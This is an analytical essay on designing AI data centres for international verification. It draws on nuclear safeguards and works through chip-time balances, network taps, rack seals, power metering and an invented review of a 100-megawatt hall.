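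Nuclear experience also suggests that equipment both sides have to trust is hard to build. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. The paper proposes that each side bring its own computer and compare results, so that both need to trust only passive parts such as splitters.

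### Computation leaves no stock to measure

Nuclear accountants check a plant with a simple balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plutonium store starts with 1,000 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should hold 1,050. If the measured stock is 1,040, either 10 kilograms are missing or a measurement was wrong. This method works because plutonium does not disappear except through slow decay, which accountants can calculate.

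Inspectors could draw up a similar balance for chip time in a data center. A hall of 10,000 chips provides 1.68 million chip-hours a week. If inspectors can confirm 1.5 million hours of declared work and 100,000 hours of idling, 80,000 hours remain unexplained, or about 480 chips running all week. But chip time leaves no closing stock to measure. Inspectors who lose a camera record at a fuel pool can usually measure the fuel again, but they cannot measure afterwards what a chip did. Repeating a recorded job shows that the record is genuine, but not that the chip did nothing else.

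Even a perfect balance would not show whether the work was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen.

Theft also differs because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. An inventory would show that 8 kilograms of plutonium were missing, but it would not reveal that weights had been copied. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, either. Data center designers therefore have to put more effort into preventing theft and can rely less on detecting it afterwards.

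Chips are easier to account for than training data or algorithms. Baker and colleagues find that chips are specialized and bulky, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space. But chips give off no radiation, so a missing one is hard to find. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research center CSET that NVIDIA's location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That might show that a chip had gone abroad, but not that it had moved to the building next door.

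The significant quantity for plutonium has long stayed the same, but an equivalent threshold for AI chips would have to fall over time because developers need less and less computing to reach a given AI capability. A measurement error that hides 500 chips may be harmless at first but too large a few years later.

### Short-lived chips and missing rules

A reactor may run for 60 years with much of its original equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, or 6.6-fold in four years (1.6⁴). A data center operator with a fixed power supply therefore has a strong reason to replace its chips every few years, while the building's walls, ducts and doors stay in place.

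Designers should put whatever must last into the building and keep chip-specific equipment easy to remove. Frequent replacement also has an advantage, because the next generation of chips can include a verification feature that the last one lacked, whereas reactor designers can rarely correct an omission so soon.

The lack of agreed rules for AI data centers is harder to design around. Reactor designers can read the safeguards agreements and ask the IAEA what its inspectors will need. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances.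 Neither the call nor the draft treaty gives architects design details such as the dimensions of an inspectors' room.

What a data center's designer has to provide can depend on a single unsettled detail, such as how often inspectors will visit. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. For a data center, three visits a year might require a desk and a locked cupboard, while permanent monitoring would require offices and a workshop. Until governments decide how inspections will work, empty ducts and spare floor space are a safer investment than equipment.

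### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues in detail against the comparison. It describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which works because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Trained models are software that anyone can copy, and companies earn money by distributing them.

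The commentary also argues that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually and comes mostly from ordinary commercial uses. It favors building on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and argues that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, also consider nuclear technology and AI very different. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that IAEA safeguards give confidence about nuclear facilities but doubts that the model suits AI.

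Hatz (2025) responds to such criticism in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. She finds that many of them use nuclear history in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology, for example as a source of concepts or of warnings about what fails. Learning where a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. In one of the reviewed works, Baker (2023) argues that checking compliance with AI agreements might become no harder than nuclear problems that states have already managed, if states focus on chips and prepare the methods early.

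Defenders of the comparison also argue that nuclear control is less clear-cut than it looks. An article from RWTH Aachen, a German university, points out that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses, and that most proliferation crises were disputes over where it lay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the IAEA's first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and an AI inspectorate could start with a similarly narrow scope.

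Hatz's defence is convincing but modest, since a comparison can be a useful warning and still be a poor template. The objection about ingredients is mostly irrelevant to someone designing a hall, because it concerns who can obtain chips rather than how to check a building known to contain them. But it does limit what good design can achieve, because seals in a declared hall are of little use if the same government runs another that nobody has found.

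The objection that AI has many ordinary uses matters more to the designer. A reactor does one main job, but a data center may run work for thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the agreement. Inspectors have to check the data center without reading those customers' medical records or business plans, and nuclear safeguards offer only limited guidance on how to do that.

### What existing halls can add

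Data halls that are already running need measures that do not depend on new chips. The table combines time estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with nacicankaya's figures for taps. Percentages are shares of the data center's total cost.

| Measure | What a running hall needs | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Declarations and updates after each sale | Under 1 year |
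| Jointly watched gates | Cameras and checks at existing entrances | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for chips' power or traffic | Meters and cabling | 1–3 years |
| Taps on outside connections | Cabling and standard electronics | About 0.01% |
| Taps on optical links between chips | Splitters and, in places, new transceivers | 0.2–1.5% |
| Taps on copper links inside racks | Modified parts from the vendor | At least 1 year before manufacturing |
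| Tamper-proof enclosure with a monitoring processor | A new device added to existing chips | 2–5 years |
| Protected computing that resists a state | Probably new chips | 1–4 years |

The time estimates, which date from November 2024, assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the report expresses low confidence in most of them. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, found that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on these tools as a small group.

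Cost is a weaker reason for delay. For a data center of 200,000 chips costing $9.3 billion, nacicankaya estimates that the materials for tapping the outside connections would cost $885,000, even at 100 times the expected traffic. Taps on the optical links between chips would cost between $19 million and $140 million at the percentages in the table. They would also miss traffic that stays on copper inside a rack. In some of Google's systems, more than 9,000 chips form one group, so taps placed only between groups could miss an entire training run.

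Operators could also restrict what chips can do instead of observing what they do. Inspectors might allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not efficiently train a large model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects this to need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring.

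If governments wanted to stop training before any of these tools were ready, David expects they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) instead proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That would avoid the wait for new devices, but it would also show auditors the secrets the devices are meant to protect.

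Remote video tours are less intrusive. Staff would show inspectors the racks and serial numbers over a live link, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that an operator could replace the video with an AI-generated one in real time. Occasional unannounced visits would make faking the video much riskier.

Building verification in from the start therefore saves money mainly on the building and its cables. Ordinary chips have the same weaknesses in a new hall as in an old one. The operator of an old hall gets a partial second chance to build verification in whenever it replaces the chips, because workers already have the racks open and the network disconnected.

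### Illustration: reviewing a planned 100-megawatt hall

In this invented review, a company plans a hall with 1,000 racks, each using 100 kilowatts and holding 72 chips, for a total of 72,000 chips. The company will use the hall mostly to answer customers' requests. An agreement requires it to declare its large computing jobs. A fire engineer, a security planner and an inspector go through six decisions before anyone settles where the walls will go.

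| Decision | Conflict | Possible settlement | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | Fast escape against theft of chips | Doors that open only outward, with alarms and a check at the assembly point | How to search a crowd for something that gives off no radiation |
| Rack seals | Quick repairs against an unbroken record | Seal each tray and open it only at a repair bench | Whether seals survive heat and frequent handling |
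| Network boundary | Service and secrecy against a full record of traffic | One boundary room with duplicate taps, whose output the operator can also see | How much hidden traffic gets through |
| Power metering | Detailed readings against leaks about the computation | Hourly totals for each row of racks | How much power the declared work should need |
| Emergency shutdown | Cutting all power against keeping inspectors' records | Separate low-voltage batteries for meters and cameras | Whether an agreement could order a shutdown |
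| Inspectors' room | Closeness to the racks against keeping visitors out | A room on the edge of the secure zone with its own exit | Its size |

Rack seals cause the most work. At Meta's rate of hardware failures, a hall this size would have about 115 failures a week. If each rack had one seal and an inspector attended every two-hour repair, inspections would take 230 hours a week, or about six full-time inspectors. If each tray were sealed instead, technicians could swap in a spare at once and take the faulty tray to the bench unopened. Inspectors would then attend only the opening and resealing, which at half an hour per tray would take 58 hours a week.

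At the network boundary, the security planner worries about capacity. The hall needs about 217 gigabits per second to serve its customers, based on nacicankaya's figure of 0.77 gigabits per second for every 256 chips. A thief who controlled that connection could send out a 2-terabyte model in 74 seconds. A tap would record the theft but not stop it, so the operator needs its own filter in the same room.

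The taps must not become a weak point either. At nacicankaya's example revenue of $100,000 a day for each group of 256 chips, an interruption would cost $28 million a day, which justifies a second tap and cable. Operators could still hide signals in the timing or format of messages, at about 100 bits per second by a rough, untested estimate. At that rate, stealing the model would take some 5,000 years, but an operator could send out the results of secret work, at roughly 500 pages of text a day.

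A single power meter for the whole hall would be too crude, because a 5 percent error in the expected power is 5 megawatts, enough to run 3,600 chips. With a meter on each row of 20 racks, a 5 percent error equals the power of one rack. An operator could then no longer hide a large job in one row, but could still spread it thinly across all 50 rows. The fire engineer says the meters and cables must also withstand peaks, since ASHRAE, an engineering society, warns that chips can briefly draw up to 50 percent more than their rated power.

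The shutdown switch is easier to reconcile with verification than the fire engineer feared. Chips cannot compute without power, so if a battery-powered meter shows that the supply stayed off, the inspector does not need a record of network traffic for that period. The cameras still have to run, because someone could remove chips while the power is off. The inspector gets no control over the switch. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification equipment that can also enforce an agreement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

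The inspectors' room needs power and cooling for a rack of computers that check samples of the hall's work. The three specialists allow for two racks and leave an empty duct to the boundary room next door. They then work through a fire scenario and find that a fire could destroy both the taps and the inspectors' stored records. They decide to keep a second copy of the records at the far end of the building, which at this stage means adding one more cable to the drawings.
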